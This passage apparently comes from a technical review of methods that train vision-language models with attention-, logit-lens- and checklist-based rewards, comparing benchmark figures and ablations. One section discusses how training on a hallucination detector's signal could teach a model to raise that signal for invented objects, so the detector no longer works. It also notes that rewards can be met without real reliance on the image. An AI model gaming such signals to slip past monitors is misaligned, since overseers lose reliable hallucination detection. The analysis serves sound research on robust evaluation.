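| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 65.2% | 63.3% | 26.5% |
| VPPO | 65.1% | 62.9% | 41.9% |
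| Faithful-MR1 | 61.3% | 66.7% | 45.1% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all facts that a solution both stated and used, which is about 41% in every row. The paper emphasises the rise in the middle column, but the Faithful-MR1 model left fewer stated facts unused because it wrote shorter solutions that stated fewer facts. VPPO raised accuracy by 15 points but hardly changed either of the first two columns. Much of what these models learned may therefore be better mathematics or answer formatting rather than better use of the diagram.

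Chen, Xu and colleagues aim their rewards at visual forgetting, the disputed claim that models neglect the image as they write. Remember-R1 adds three rewards to the one for a correct answer:

- The vocabulary reward counts words from a checked list of visible things, and counts them for more if they appear late in the solution.
- The memory reward is 1 plus the average attention to the image at the end of the solution, minus the average at the start.
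- The region reward is the share of image attention that falls on boxed evidence, with more weight on later tokens.

A wrong solution can earn all three rewards. The memory reward has the same weakness as the ratio above. A model whose attention to the image falls from 0.30 to 0.10 earns 0.80, while one whose attention falls from 0.12 to 0.10 earns 0.98, even though it attended less to the image overall.

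Averaged over the paper's seven benchmarks, the 3B model scored 54.8% when trained on answers alone and 57.6% with all three rewards. Leaving out the region reward lowered the score by 2.0 points, leaving out the vocabulary reward lowered it by 1.7, and leaving out the memory reward, which targets forgetting most directly, lowered it by only 1.1. Chen, Xu and colleagues also show that attention to the image declines more slowly after training. This confirms that the training took effect, but it is weak evidence that the model relies more on the image, because they rewarded attention.

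### A loss on attention, checked by covering the evidence

A better check uses a measure that the training never touched. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, provide one for their method, Attentive-CoT (Att-CoT). It fine-tunes models on written reasoning and adds two losses. One penalises a high probability for the final answer in the first half of the reasoning. The other is

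$$L_{\text{attention}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the attention that reasoning token $t$ pays to the image, averaged over all heads and layers. Doubling the attention at every token lowers this loss by 0.69, wherever in the image the extra attention goes. A model could satisfy it by attending more to attention sinks in the background.

Sinha and colleagues therefore took 500 questions that every compared model answered correctly with the original picture, covered the region needed to answer each one, and measured how far each model's confidence in the correct answer fell. On CLEVR, a set of drawn scenes, confidence fell by 59.9 points for Att-CoT and 28.1 for plain fine-tuning. On charts, it fell by 44.2 and 15.6 points. This is the strongest evidence in these studies that training on an attention signal can make a model depend more on the relevant content. Covering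 an equal area elsewhere in the picture would show whether the model had instead become more sensitive to any damage.

The test compares complete models, so it can't credit the attention loss in particular. An ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives some reason for doubt. Sinha and colleagues measured the attention paid to the image while writing the answer relative to the attention paid during the reasoning, and also how much the correct answer's log-probability depended on having the picture:

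| Training | Attention during answer ÷ attention during reasoning | Dependence on the picture | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.386 | 0.41 | 84.2% |
| With the early-answer loss | 0.314 | 0.42 | 84.7% |
| With the attention loss | 0.244 | 0.43 | 85.6% |
| With both | 0.230 | 0.43 | 86.5% |

The attention loss changed the attention ratio by more than a third but dependence on the image by only about a twentieth. Attention can evidently shift a lot without much change in how heavily the model relies on the image.

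Across all six models, dependence on the picture was higher with Att-CoT than with plain fine-tuning in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. But plain fine-tuning had often reduced it, and in half of the 18 combinations the model trained with Att-CoT still depended less on the picture than it had before any fine-tuning. For InternVL3.5-8B on CLEVR, dependence was 0.59 before fine-tuning, −0.03 after plain fine-tuning and 0.18 after Att-CoT. In such cases, Att-CoT offsets only part of the loss caused by learning to imitate written reasoning.

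A loss could also act on logit-lens readings instead of attention. For an image token $i$ on a microwave, it might be $-\ln p_i(\text{microwave})$, which trains the token's vector to decode to the object's name. This would directly raise internal confidence, the detection score based on the highest lens probability at any image token. But the model might learn to produce "microwave" at any patch of kitchen worktop, and the detector would then accept an invented microwave in a new picture.

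### Does a detector survive training on its signal?

Suppose a model's attention to the image averages 0.30 for real objects and 0.20 for invented ones, so that attention helps to tell them apart. Training that rewards attention at every word might raise both averages to 0.40. Attention would then be useless for detecting invented objects, even if the model invented as many as before. Attention would also become a worse detector if training corrected errors that occurred because the model attended too little to the image, but in that case the model would invent fewer objects. The attention figures alone would not distinguish the two outcomes.

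None of these studies reports testing a hallucination detector before and after training on its signal. Ye and colleagues come closest. They found that hallucinated words in captions had lower dependency than truthful ones before training, and that average dependency rose steadily during training with PGPO. Their main experiments don't repeat the caption comparison on the trained model, so it is unknown whether the gap between hallucinated and truthful words grew, shrank or disappeared.

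Such a test would need a control model that received the same amount of training, but not on the signal. A detector can be less accurate on a further-trained model even when the training didn't target its signal, as happened with the Instruction Lens Score on LLaVA. If the detector did worse only on the model trained on the signal, and both models hallucinated at similar rates, that model would have learned to raise the signal for invented objects too.

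The risk should be smaller when training and monitoring use different signals, as when Sinha and colleagues trained on attention and tested by covering the evidence. Some risk remains because many detectors share inputs. SVAR and HaloProbe both use attention to the image, and the logit-lens consistency check uses it to choose patches, so a training loss on attention could weaken all three.

### Separate credit for seeing and for reasoning

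Training can also reward correct statements about the picture instead of an internal signal. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho and colleagues start from a problem with GRPO's single reward. If the vision encoder captures a length correctly but the language model makes an arithmetic mistake, the negative advantage updates both modules. If the model misreads the length but reaches the right answer by luck, training reinforces the misreading.

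Their method, Module-Specific Policy Optimization (MSPO), gives the encoder its own reward. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote short questions about facts visible in each diagram, such as "What length is marked on AB?", leaving out any that the problem's text already answered. The model being trained answers each problem's questions 12 times. Each set of answers gets a positive reward if more than 70% are correct and a negative one otherwise.

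The reward depends on the strength of the evidence. One correct answer to a one-question checklist earns only 0.02, while four out of four earn 0.66. The reward is based on the probability that the model's true accuracy exceeds 70%, starting from a uniform prior over that accuracy. The method then compares the rewards within the group, as GRPO does, and uses the result to update only the encoder. It uses the final answer to train the projector and the language model.

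Cho and colleagues compared several ways of assigning the two rewards in a 3B model, with these averages over seven benchmarks:

| Encoder learns from | Projector learns from | Language model learns from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Final answer | Final answer | 35.20% |
| Nothing (frozen) | Final answer | Final answer | 35.87% |
| Both | Final answer | Final answer | 36.13% |
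| Both | Both | Both | 34.00% |
| Checklist | Checklist | Final answer | 35.36% |
| Checklist | Final answer | Final answer | 37.21% |

Freezing the encoder worked slightly better than training it on final answers, which suggests that a correct answer is a poor indicator of whether the model perceived the image correctly. Training the whole model on both rewards worked worst, so the checklist seems to be an equally poor training signal for the language model. The differences are small and the training was short, but the 7B model also improved, from 41.98% with GRPO to 44.03% with MSPO.

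Perception improved only a little. On problems held out from training, the MSPO model gave 7,084 correct checklist answers out of 11,316, or 62.6%, compared with 61.1% for PAPO, a method that compares predictions on original and altered pictures. These answers have reference solutions, so the model can't raise its score just by redirecting attention, though it could still guess. A checklist about lengths and angles also won't teach a model to stop mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. A better encoder wouldn't help where the language model fails to use information already in the image tokens.

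### Better scores and fewer hallucinations

Nearly all of the gains above are in accuracy on mathematics, charts and general questions. A model can improve on these by calculating better, without inventing fewer objects. The one benchmark aimed at hallucination in the main results is HallusionBench, which tests visual illusions and errors driven by language, in *Faithful-MR1*:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
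|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| GRPO | 67.2% | 69.3% |
| VPPO | 67.7% | 70.8% |
| Faithful-MR1 | 68.0% | 69.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning again provides most of the improvement, and the internal signals add 0.5 to 1.5 points. On the 7B model, Faithful-MR1 beats GRPO by an average of 3.4 points across all seven benchmarks, but by only 0.5 on HallusionBench. HallusionBench also provides little evidence about descriptions. Comparing the share of invented objects in captions of equal length before and after training would test the claim more directly.

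The cost of training varies more than the benefit:

| Method | Added computation | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| VPPO | About 10% more training time | None |
| PGPO | 10.6% more training time | None |
| Faithful-MR1 | One more pass per sampled solution | Boxes for 19,200 examples |
| Remember-R1 | Not reported | Words and boxes for 38,657 examples |
| Att-CoT | No extra passes | Written reasoning, which plain fine-tuning also needs |
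| MSPO | About 26 minutes more per update than GRPO (3B model, one GPU) | 6,628 checklist questions |

MSPO adds about seven hours over the 16 updates that Cho and colleagues ran. Unlike contrastive decoding, these methods don't require a second run of the model after training.
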